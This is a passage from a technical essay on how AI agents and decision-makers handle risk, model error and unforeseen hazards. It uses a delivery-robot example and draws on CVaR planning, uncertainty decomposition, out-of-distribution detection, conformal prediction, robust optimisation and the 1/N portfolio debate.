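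CVaR can cause similar reversals even when every probability is known. Suppose a robot works at site A on half its days and at site B on the other half, and scores each plan by the average of its worst half of outcomes. At B, a trip is worth 0 or 8 with equal chances. At A, the robot can take a safe route worth 4, or a risky one worth 9 on 90% of trips and −14 on the rest. Before the robot knows which site it will visit, planning to take the safe route at A scores 2 and planning to take the risky one scores 1.8, so it chooses the safe route. Once it arrives at A, the risky route scores 4.4 and the safe route scores 4, so it switches to the risky route.

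Such reversals make CVaR hard to plan with. Chow and colleagues also published an algorithm that works backwards, as ordinary planners do, while tracking how much of the adversary's budget remains. Others built on it, including for the motion planning of automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) then gave a counterexample in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. The algorithm in effect lets the agent choose its action at each site after seeing how the adversary has divided the budget, but a real agent has to commit to a plan first. In the two-site example, the algorithm would put the best plan's score at 2.16, although no plan scores more than 2.

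The theorem about the adversary still holds, because it concerns the score of a given plan, and Hau and colleagues confirm that one can still evaluate a fixed plan step by step. But Godbout and Durand show that the algorithm's score for its own plan is never too low and may be too high, so a plan can look safer than it is. They also prove that no single policy of this kind can be best for every share α, and advise designers to train a separate one for each level of caution they need. Methods that instead track the reward earned so far remain correct but need more computation.

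Another fix is to apply CVaR afresh at every step. Plans then stay consistent, but the adversary gets a new budget each time. On the path with a 10% chance of ice and a 10% chance of losing grip, the robot would plan as if it were sure to slip. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a study of route planning for planetary rovers, describes both step-by-step CVaR and CVaR for the whole journey.

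Defenders of ambiguity aversion face a similar trade-off. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 that an agent should hold only sets of distributions that fit together from one stage to the next, which is the same rectangularity assumption that robust planners use. This removes the reversals, but in the urn example, an agent that will learn whether the ball is yellow must now allow for any chance of red between 1/9 and 1, even though it knows that exactly 30 balls are red. "Black or yellow" then scores 0 and "red or yellow" scores 1/3, so the agent no longer makes the choices that the theory was meant to justify.

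Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed another approach in 2007, in which the agent revises its beliefs in whatever way keeps its original plan the best one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to any beliefs that depend on anything except facts. They think people make the choices Ellsberg described out of a habit carried over from situations where somebody else might rig the odds, which makes sense there but is a mistake when nobody can tamper with the urn.

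That is a plausible account of the experiments, but it doesn't show that a designer should trust a single distribution. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves credit the pioneers of the ambiguity literature with exposing a real weakness in Bayesian methods, which don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. The robot with slip rates of 0.5% and 10% on its list was consistent but lost 5 on every trip. The better argument for a cautious rule is that it provides a guarantee over a stated range of errors, whether or not anyone prefers known odds.

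The simplest way to keep that guarantee is for the agent to choose a complete plan at the start and carry it out, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have their investor do. This is easier for a machine than for a person, since the designer can program the robot not to reconsider. The robot would then bet on black after paying for the yellow prize. This is defensible because the two bets together secure the 2/3 chance. But a plan can only cover discoveries that somebody foresaw. If nobody foresaw that the site might have barriers and the robot learns of them halfway through a shift, it has to reconsider.

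## Whether an agent can tell which kind of risk it faces

The robot should carry on after bad luck, take better measurements if its estimate of the slip rate is wrong, and stop or ask someone if it meets a barrier it has no concept of. It can match its response to the risk only if something it observes differs between these cases.

### Chance and ignorance in one prediction

Machine-learning researchers split the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the true probabilities, and it corresponds to known risk. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and more data or a better model can reduce it. It should include model error, and some engineers hope it will also reveal unmodelled risks.

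A common way to estimate both is an ensemble, a group of models that all predict the same thing. Engineers usually train one neural network several times on the same data, starting each copy from different random settings. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the standard formula for dividing up the result:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' averages

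The first term is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic one. The formula can be applied to the robot by counting a slip as 1 and a safe crossing as 0. A member that predicts a slip rate of p then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p).

| Slip rates from two members | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
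| 1% and 3% | 0.0196 | 0.0195 | 0.0001 |

The average slip rate is 50% in each of the first two rows. In the first, every member predicts about a 50% chance of slipping, so asking an expert about the path would probably not help. In the second, one member is badly wrong, and an expert could identify which one.

The last row shows a weakness with rare harms. Chance makes up more than 99% of the total, even though the better route depends entirely on which member is right. A robot that asked for help only when the epistemic share was large would never ask about a disagreement like the two surveyors'.

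### Members that agree and are wrong

An ensemble's disagreement reflects only what differs between its members. Copies of one network share data, design and training method, so they can also share a mistake. Training methods usually favour smooth functions, to stop a network from memorising noise, and this biases every copy in the same way.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect with ten networks and an artificial curve. The curve oscillated rapidly on the left, where the data had almost no noise, and was simple on the right, where the data were noisy. The networks smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, so the epistemic estimate there was low even though the predictions were wrong. The aleatoric estimate was too high because it included the networks' errors.

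The same thing could happen to the robot's predictions of its stopping distance. Suppose it needs 2 metres on dry ground and 2.5 on one wet stretch, but every network smooths over the difference and predicts 2 for both. Each prediction for the wet stretch is then off by half a metre, so the networks learn a noise variance of 0.5² = 0.25 there. The robot would treat a consistent error as random noise.

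Jiménez and colleagues also trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 fresh datasets, to see how much predictions vary when the data change too. The ensemble had missed that part of the variation, and every other method they tested also gave estimates that were too low. They advise treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

Models from different companies can share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models, without internet access, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't identify which one. Some of the hardest questions referred to documents the models hadn't seen,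 which explains part of the shared failure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Adding more accurate models to an ensemble may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to notice.

### Testing the split against known answers

Researchers have often tested the split by checking how closely the two estimates correlate. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that most methods' estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 means that both rank the inputs in the same order. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the correlation for one model reached 0.91. If the two estimates nearly always rise together, an agent can't learn much from comparing them.

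Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties may also be correlated. If a predictor makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous inputs, good estimates of both should rise together.

Settling this requires data for which the true uncertainties are known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built such data by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating the outcomes themselves. They could then calculate which functions were still plausible given the training data, and how much avoidable error a predictor should expect across them. They compared 17 methods with these true values:

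- For aleatoric uncertainty, the rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86.
- For epistemic uncertainty, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

The better methods are informative about how much the model has left to learn on each input, but even the best often rank inputs wrongly. Every method tracked the spread of plausible functions more closely than it tracked the predictor's expected avoidable error, which also includes any systematic bias. This matches what Jiménez and colleagues found.

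Data from Wizgall and colleagues partly support the objection about correlation. The true spread and the true noise had a rank correlation of 0.42. The two estimates from an ordinary ensemble of neural networks had a rank correlation of 0.36, so by that measure they were no more correlated than the true values. For one method the correlation was 1.00, which makes its second estimate redundant.

Training the two estimates on different targets can also separate them. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses one part of a network to predict the model's own errors and another to predict ambiguity in the labels. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that, with this kind of design, one estimate tracks errors and the other tracks disagreement among human labellers,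 but the second works only if the training data record that disagreement. The robot's owner would therefore have to pay several people to label the same pictures. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that the epistemic estimate can vanish as networks grow.

How much the split matters depends on what the agent does with it. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule for declining to predict compares a weighted sum with a threshold:

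(1 − w) × aleatoric + w × epistemic, with w between ½ and 1

Setting w = ½ counts the two kinds equally, which suits an agent that wants as few errors as possible. Setting w = 1 counts only the epistemic part, which suits an agent that wants to avoid only the errors a better predictor would avoid. A robot deciding whether to take the long route is closer to the first case, because that route avoids both bad luck and mistakes. A robot deciding whether to call a human is closer to the second, because the human may know the true slip rate but can't foresee an individual slip.

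### Unfamiliar inputs that look certain

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty might not reveal a barrier. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-world recognition by Boult and colleagues, states the problem as "uncertain is not unknown", since unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a classifier can confidently mislabel something unlike its training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. If a photograph of an aeroplane has some of the features that mark dogs, the classifier will confidently label it a dog. Its uncertainty concerns only which of the two labels fits, so it doesn't reflect the possibility that neither does.

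More data of the same kind makes an agent's epistemic uncertainty a worse guide to unmodelled risks. A classifier trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would have no epistemic uncertainty left about how to separate them, but it could still be given a picture of an aeroplane.

An anomaly detector tries to measure directly how unlike the training data each input is, and it rejects inputs that score above a threshold. Dietterich encountered the problem when his group trained a classifier to identify 54 kinds of insects found in freshwater streams, where the mix of species indicates pollution. The classifier was about 90% accurate on those 54, but real samples also contained other species, leaves and twigs, which it had to assign to one of its categories. The group tried rejecting images on which the classifier had low confidence. When they set the threshold so that wrong rejections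 and wrong acceptances were equally common, the system rejected over 20% of the familiar insects and accepted over 20% of the novel objects.

Dietterich then tested a separate anomaly detector, which was trained on images of the letters A and B and had to flag the other 24 letters as novel. To miss fewer than 5% of the novel letters, it had to flag 50% of the familiar ones too, so a robot with that detector would stop on half of its ordinary trips.

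Later detectors do better, though how much better depends on the test. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) reports an experiment with 80 familiar image classes and 20 novel ones. Two detectors that measured distances between a network's internal features scored 0.51 and 0.44. A simpler method, which flags an image if the network's highest raw class score is low, scored 0.72. With more careful training, the same method has scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on various tests.

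Dietterich's explanation is that these networks detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because all the usual features are there. By the same logic, a robot that recognises an open path by its paving and kerbs could still classify the path as open when there is a barrier raised above it. But a familiar object half hidden behind a bin could set off a false alarm.

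Li and colleagues tested 14 image models and found that detectors based on the models' confidence missed over 60% of novel images on average when their thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. The largest model they examined was trained on internet-scale data. A detector that used its features and had seen examples of both familiar and novel images still scored below 0.95 AUROC on a hard test, where 1 is perfect, because some novel images had features just like those of familiar images.

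A designer could instead train the classifier with an extra category for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Like the catch-all hypothesis, the extra category was useful mainly for things similar to those somebody had already thought of.

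The wine experiment by Wizgall and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the kind of novelty. They trained models on the chemistry of white wines and used the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. The best methods scored 0.98, because most red wines lie far from the white ones on the measurements. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The two methods that had estimated epistemic uncertainty best in the main tests fell to 0.53 and 0.55, and the best ensemble scored 0.67. A classifier trained on both colours reached 0.95, so the measurements could still separate the wines, but a detector trained only on white wines had little information about which measurements to use.

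### A guarantee for novel categories

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) gives the first general guarantee for detecting novel items. The designer sets the share of novel items to be caught, and with high probability the detector will catch that share. The method needs a set of familiar examples, a second, unlabelled set that mixes familiar and novel ones, and an upper limit on the share of novel items in the second set.

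Suppose that at some threshold the robot's detector flags 10% of familiar images and 14% of images from a new site, where 5% of images show something novel. If r is the share of novel images it flags, then

0.14 = 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × r

so r is 90%. The designer can measure how well the detector finds novel things without labelling any of them, and can lower the threshold if 90% isn't enough.

The calculation is very sensitive to small errors, though. If the true figure for the new site were 13.5% instead of 14%, r would be 80%. Measuring that figure with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 4,800 images. If only 1% of images showed something novel, estimating r with the same precision would take about 96,000.

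The guarantee also assumes that novel items all come from one fixed distribution. It could cover barriers if some already appeared in the mixed images, but not a new kind of machine that the owner installs next month.

### What the agent's own record can show

An agent can also compare its past predictions with what happened. The amount of data it needs depends on what it predicts. If the robot expects to stop in 2 metres, give or take 5 centimetres, a single stop of 2.5 metres shows that something is wrong. A predicted slip rate takes far longer to check, because even on a dangerous path most crossings are safe.

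Engineers use change-point tests to detect when a process has changed. In the standard version that Dietterich describes, the agent compares its latest k observations with the k before them, so it notices a change about k steps late. The table shows roughly how large k must be for the robot to detect a rise from a slip rate of 1%. The test gives a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty and catches a real change four times out of five.

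| New slip rate | Trips in each window (k) | Expected loss over k trips, compared with the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 15,600 | 7,800 |
| 2% | 1,830 | 7,300 |
| 3% | 600 | 5,400 |
| 10% | 80 | 3,500 |

The robot loses less per trip to a small error than to a large one, but small errors take so much longer to find that its total loss is greater. A designer who knows what causes slips therefore has a reason to monitor something that varies less than slips do, such as wheel grip.

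A running score is faster if the designer can specify the change in advance. To detect a rise in the slip rate from 1% to 3%, the robot adds 1.10 to the score for each slip and subtracts 0.02 for each safe crossing, never letting the total fall below zero. Each adjustment is the logarithm of the ratio of the event's probability at 3% to its probability at 1%. If the alarm is set at 4.3, five slips within about 60 trips will trigger it. The robot then detects the rise after about 270 trips on average and has a false alarm about once in 10,000 trips.

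Conformal prediction uses the record of past errors to put margins around new predictions. Suppose the robot has predicted the length of 999 trips. It sorts its errors by size, finds that the 950th smallest is 40 seconds, and from then on gives each prediction a margin of 40 seconds either way. The next trip will fall inside the margin with a probability of at least 95%, however bad the underlying model is, provided that the 1,000 trips were equally likely to have come in any order. A 95% margin needs at least 19 past trips, and a 99.9% margin needs at least 999.

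The guarantee holds only on average over all trips. If 5% of trips take place on frosty mornings, the margins could be wrong on all of those trips and right on the rest. Jiménez and colleagues add that conformal prediction doesn't separate chance from ignorance, so a wide margin could come from either. In Dietterich's letter test, conformal prediction was also worse than the anomaly detector at finding novel letters.

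Conformal margins are still useful as an alarm. If 15 of the next 100 trips fall outside a 95% margin, conditions have almost certainly changed. The alarm can work even when the robot has no concept of what changed. For example, a barrier that delayed the robot every afternoon would lengthen its trips, and the trips outside the margin would show that the model had stopped working.

When a robot's predictions start to fail, the errors alone don't show why. The robot could try adjusting the numbers in its model until its predictions fit again. If a higher slip rate is enough, the problem was probably model error. If no adjustment works, something may be missing from the model. But a flexible model can fit almost anything. If the model allows for random delays, for example, the robot could fit the delays caused by an unmodelled barrier just by increasing the amount of noise.

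A record also leaves out harm that somebody else prevented. In an example from Dietterich's 2024 talk, an automated car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the car's log shows that it kept the required distance. Dietterich wants such systems to work out what would have happened if the other person hadn't reacted.

### Language models that guess

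A language model can respond "I don't know", which makes its handling of ignorance easier to measure. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge with *AA-Omniscience*, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives no points for declining to answer. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

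In tests by Artificial Analysis in October and November 2026, leading models guessed on between 4% and 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly. This rate can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

Guessing also greatly affects the overall score, which runs from −100 to 100. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly would score 36 if it guessed on 59% of the rest, and 58 if it guessed on only 4% of them. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in October, 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

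A model can have a low rate of guessing without knowing much. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. The useful skill is declining the questions a model would otherwise get wrong, so the rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy.

A test of factual questions shows whether a model tends to hold back when it lacks an answer. A model that guesses half the time when it could decline seems a poor choice for deciding alone whether an agent's action is safe. But the test is easier than acting in one way, because each question points to a possible gap in the model's knowledge and so makes it a known unknown. Nobody asks the robot whether a barrier might come down, so even a model that never guessed could plan a route under one. The test is harder in another way, since an agent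 at work can often look a fact up or try an action on a small scale first.

Tests of agents carrying out tasks give more encouraging evidence about dangers the agents can recognise. The language models in Plaut's test became safer and hardly less helpful when told to quit if they couldn't rule out harm. If they had quit at random, helpfulness should have fallen much further, so they probably distinguished risky tasks from safe ones once they were told to look for risk. The graders could score only the kinds of harm they had thought to check for.

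## How much performance caution costs

An agent that can't reliably tell bad luck from a bad model has to be cautious before it knows whether it needs to be, which lowers its performance on every ordinary trip. A robot that takes the long route for fear of a 2% slip rate loses 1 unit per trip if the true rate is 1%. Critics of robust decision rules say that such losses add up to more than the safety is worth. Defenders reply that the losses are small when the designer chooses the range of models well. When the error is in a model's numbers, the evidence mostly favours the defenders, though it also shows that a little caution often works better than a lot.

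### An adversary with a budget

Max-min scores a plan by the worst model in a set, so the result depends heavily on the set's size. If the set includes every possible slip rate for the short route, the worst model has a rate of 100% and the route scores −490. The long route still scores 4, but only because the designer recorded that score as certain. If the set also includes every slip rate for the long route, the robot's best plan is to stay in its shed unless the reward for a delivery exceeds the penalty for a slip.

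Early robust planning had a milder form of this problem. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed a version of linear programming that assumes every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, instead requires the plan to stay within its limits as long as no more than a set number of them, Γ, take their worst values.

One of their examples is a packing problem. A planner chooses among 200 items of different values, and the chosen items may weigh at most 4,000 in total. Each item's weight could be up to 10% above or below its estimate.

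| Budget Γ | Value of the best plan | Value given up | Chance of exceeding the weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | None | About 50% |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.5% | At most 0.6% |
| 82.0 | 5,408 | 3.3% | At most 5 in a billion |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | None |

The planner can get most of the safety with little loss of performance because the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, so they largely cancel. For a given level of safety, the number of bad values it has to allow for grows only with the square root of the number of uncertain quantities. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, it has to allow for about 34 bad values out of 200, but only about 234 out of 10,000.

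The robot's owner could use the same method to decide how many deliveries to promise in a 480-minute shift if each trip takes 10 minutes, give or take 2. The owner could promise 48 deliveries by assuming that every trip takes 10 minutes, or 40 by assuming that every trip takes 12. With a budget that keeps the chance of running late below about 1%, the owner would promise 44. But if frost slows every trip in the shift, the errors no longer cancel out, and only the promise of 40 is safe.

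Full protection lowered performance by only 5.5% in the packing problem because no weight could be wrong by more than 10%. A budget for the number of errors doesn't help much when the designer can't put a limit on the size of each error.

### A test on bus engines

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) studies how much performance is lost through caution in a monthly decision. A maintenance manager either services a bus or replaces its engine. Servicing costs more as the engine's mileage grows, while a replacement costs a fixed amount. The manager doesn't know how far the bus will travel next month, but has 4,292 monthly readings from 37 real buses.

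Blesch and Eisenhauer compared two ways of using those readings. The first treats the estimated mileage distribution as true. The second plans for the worst distribution the data can't reject at confidence level ω, so a higher ω means more caution and ω = 0 means none. With 55 readings for each mileage level, setting ω to 0.95 raises the assumed chance of a month with 10,000 miles or more from 1.2% to 2.5%. The cautious manager keeps old engines for longer. At 75,000 miles, this manager has a 43% chance of choosing another service over a new engine, compared with 25% for a manager who trusts the estimates.

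When the buses' true mileage followed the worst case for ω = 0.95, the trusting rule did about 14% worse than predicted. This figure doesn't show the advantage of a robust rule, because a robust rule's costs would also be higher in that case than under the estimates. In direct comparisons, the trusting rule did better than the robust rules when the estimates were right or only mildly wrong. A robust rule with ω = 0.5 did better than the trusting rule once the truth was worse than the worst case for ω = 0.2, and the more cautious rule, with ω = 0.95, did so once the truth was worse than the worst case for about ω = 0.5.

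They also asked which ω a manager should choose before seeing any data. For each of many possible true distributions, they drew 100 samples of 55 readings and simulated the resulting decisions. The best ω depended on the standard of success:

- **Best result in the worst world:** ω = 0.36.
- **Smallest possible regret:** ω = 0.1. Regret is the shortfall from what the manager could have achieved by knowing the truth.
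- **Best average, with all worlds weighted equally:** ω = 0, so the manager should trust the estimates.

The standards also disagree about the robot's route if its slip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. The worst-case standard favours the long route because the short one might be worth 0. The regret standard favours the short route because its regret is at most 4, when the slip rate is 2%, while the long route's regret can reach 6, when it is 0. A plain average also favours the short route, giving it a value of 5.

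Even the most pessimistic standard led to a moderate ω. The robust rules were also more cautious than their ω suggests, because they let the adversary choose a distribution separately at each mileage level, although the same one applied at all of them. The test overstates how much doubt about mileage mattered for the real fleet, because Blesch and Eisenhauer raised both kinds of cost above their estimated values. They did this because doubt hardly affected the decisions at the estimated values.

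### What learned policies lose

The bus manager can calculate the best plan from a table of probabilities. Many AI agents instead use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and repeat those that earn more reward. In recent tests of robust and cautious methods, the performance lost in ordinary conditions ranged from almost none to enough to give the lowest score of any method tested.

Caution reduces performance least in an example from control theory that involves no learning. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares a robust controller with the usual optimal one. The robust controller performed better under the worst disturbances in the permitted range, and not substantially worse when the disturbances were as expected. A small change to an optimal plan usually reduces performance only slightly. The robot has only two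 routes, so it can't make small changes and loses 1 per trip when it switches unnecessarily.

*DR-SAC* (2025) presents a robust version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. On a simulated pendulum, the robust version did 35% better than plain SAC after the researchers changed the pendulum's length by 20%. They left another robust method, RFQI, out of that comparison because it did badly even on the normal pendulum. The ordinary algorithm behind RFQI also failed there, so RFQI's poor result is not evidence that robustness reduces performance.

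In other cases, caution improves performance only when conditions change a lot. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) compared ordinary and robust policies in a small simulated world. The ordinary policy's performance fell sharply as the researchers altered the world, but the robust policies did not all outperform it until the alteration passed 0.6 on the researchers' scale.

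*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) tested agents that learn with help from an expert controller, including Residual SAC, in which the agent learns corrections to the expert's actions. In one task, Residual SAC was the only method that still earned a positive return after the researchers disturbed the expert's actions or the agent's observations, but its best performance without disturbances was the lowest of all the methods. This trade-off didn't appear in a test that only made the expert worse during training.

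All of these are simulations in which the researchers chose what to disturb. A method that handles a longer pendulum may do no better than other methods when something happens that nobody thought to simulate.

### Ignoring the estimates

An agent can also avoid estimation errors by not using estimates. In finance, the standard way to divide money among assets is to estimate each asset's average return, variance and correlations with the others, and calculate the best mix. The simplest alternative is to put 1/N of the money into each of N assets.

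*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) tested 14 portfolio rules against an equal split across assets, using seven sets of monthly returns. Each month, a rule could use only the previous ten years of data. The table gives three of the results as Sharpe ratios. A Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return.

| Assets | Best mix, with hindsight | Best mix, from past data | Equal shares |
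|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US market | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| National stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, plus four factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

With perfect knowledge, optimising would have at least doubled the Sharpe ratio in the first and third rows. With estimates, it did much worse than equal shares, which use no estimates. None of the 14 rules consistently beat equal shares, even the Bayesian and robust rules that allow for errors in the estimates.

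DeMiguel and colleagues explain the failure with two nearly identical assets. Both have a true average return of 8% a year and the same variance, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best mix is half of each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into it and bets 535% against the other. An error of one percentage point has this effect because the formula optimises as if the estimated difference were real, which is an extreme case of the problem with optimisers that Dietterich warned about.

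For typical US stocks, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic formula would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50. Most of the damage comes from errors in the estimated average returns. A rule that used only the variances and correlations, and banned bets against an asset, had the best Sharpe ratios of the 14 rules. An agent can therefore gain a lot by ignoring its least reliable estimates and keeping the others.

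A robust rule can even produce equal shares. *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* (Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, 2012) shows that an equal split becomes the rational choice when the range of possible models is wide enough. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes an equal split as the exact limit of robust optimisation as ambiguity grows. The unlimited adversary that kept the robot in its shed does less damage here because the investor can spread the money across assets, so no single bad one ruins the whole portfolio.

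The result has drawn many challenges. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute it to short samples. Collins, reviewing the dispute in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, repeats their example from February 2009, when US shares had returned −5.66% over the previous 60 months and bonds about 3%. No sensible investor would have used those figures as a forecast, since nobody would hold risky shares expecting to lose money. With longer samples, or even made-up but plausible returns, Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios usually did better. They repeated the argument in a 2025 article, also called *In Defense of Optimization*. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, add that even modest forecasting skill makes optimising worthwhile.

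Defenders of equal shares suspect that researchers have picked favourable data. In a 2016 working paper, Bowei Li tested 13 rules that earlier studies had reported as better than equal shares, and found that most did worse across many datasets. Collins cites a 2018 study by Hsu and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about most claims of this kind.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, replicated the study with data up to 2023. They again found no rule that consistently beat equal shares, but more rules did so in particular cases than before. On an updated version of the data in the table's last row, the basic formula now scored 0.42 against 0.19 for equal shares, while on ten industries and the whole market it scored 0.06 against 0.22. So the 2006 result still shows that optimising on poor estimates can be worse than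 ignoring them, but it doesn't show that equal shares are best. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) finds that leaning towards equal shares helps most over short horizons, where the estimates are noisiest, and that optimised portfolios become more competitive over longer ones.

Dividing money equally also depends on how the investor lists the options, and an asset they have never heard of gets nothing. Collins asks what N, the number of equal parts, should be for someone with two bonds and three stocks. It could be five, or it could be two, with half the money in each class.

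### How much doubt the data allow

A designer who uses the multiplier rule needs a basis for choosing λ, where a lower λ means more fear of a wrong model. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent) bases the choice on statistical detection, so that the agent should fear only models that its data could not readily distinguish from its own model. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) uses the same idea to keep the amount of robustness empirically plausible.

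The method has four steps:

1. The designer picks a λ and works out the worst-case model that the rule guards against.
2. A computer generates many artificial records, each as long as the agent's real one, half of them from the agent's model and half from the worst case.
3. A statistical test guesses which model produced each record, by comparing the probabilities that the two models give it. The share of wrong guesses is called the detection error probability. At 50%, the test does no better than a coin toss.
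4. If the share is below some limit, often 10% or 20%, the worst case is too easy to detect. The designer raises λ and tries again.

For a robot whose model puts the slip rate at 1%, a limit of 10% gives roughly these results:

| Crossings in the log | Lowest λ allowed | Slip rate guarded against | Score of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 730 | 2.0% | 2.85 |
| 4,300 | 1,400 | 1.4% | 4.00 |
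| 10,000 | 2,060 | 1.3% | 4.35 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 1.1% | 4.68 |

The long route is worth 4, so the robot's choice changes in the second row. A robot that has made 1,000 crossings should still take the long route, because a true rate of 2% could easily have produced its log. After about 4,300 crossings, it could probably tell a true rate of 1.4% from one of 1%, so it can start using the short route. Quadrupling the data roughly doubles the lowest λ.

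The 10% limit is a convention, and the length of the trial depends on it. At 20% the robot would need only about 1,900 crossings before it switched, and at 5% about 7,100. It must make these crossings on the short route, because trips by the long route provide no evidence about slipping on the short one. If the true slip rate were 1.4%, a trial of 4,300 crossings would leave the owner about 4,300 worse off than using the long route.

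Economists have used the method to reconsider why shares pay so much more than safe assets. Standard theory can explain the gap only by assuming that investors dislike risk intensely. QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* describes a 2009 finding by Barillas and colleagues that much of this assumed dislike can be replaced by modest doubts investors have about their model.

This is a good answer to the critics for wrong numbers, because it ties caution to evidence and reduces it as evidence accumulates. But it assumes that future crossings will resemble past ones. It also rules out only the feared models that would probably have shown up in the log if they were true, without accounting for how likely any of the feared models are.

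### Spending on what nobody has thought of

The detection test can't be used when a risk is missing from the model, because it requires an alternative model that describes the danger, and a designer who had one would already have thought of the barrier. There is no comparable standard for how much performance to give up to guard against unmodelled risks, but several proposals for handling them imply an amount.

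| Proposal | What somebody has to supply | What it implies for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| De Morgan's rule for the chance of something new | The loss that the new thing would cause | After 4,300 trips, spend up to 0.12 a trip if the loss is 500, 1.2 if it is 5,000 and 12 if it is 50,000 |
| Steele and Stefánsson's planning for surprises | A record of surprises at similar sites | With surprises at 8 of 20 sites, each lowering the short route's value by 4, spend up to 1.6 a trip |
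| A slack, as in the work on side effects | The most that the owner will give up | Spend whatever the owner chose |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimism level β | An acceptable chance of disaster, and the starting probability of the model that predicts it | Ask for help as often as that chance requires, whatever the cost |

The answer from De Morgan's rule varies a hundredfold depending on the assumed size of a loss that nobody can estimate, though the rule looks the most precise of the four methods. A slack limits the spending but doesn't show whether it is worthwhile, while Cohen and Hutter's agent limits only the danger. The record of similar sites is the only method that bases the size of the loss on experience, so it seems the best guide where such a record exists. But it is a poor guide to rare disasters. If none of 20 sites has had a death, the true share of sites with a death could still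 be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

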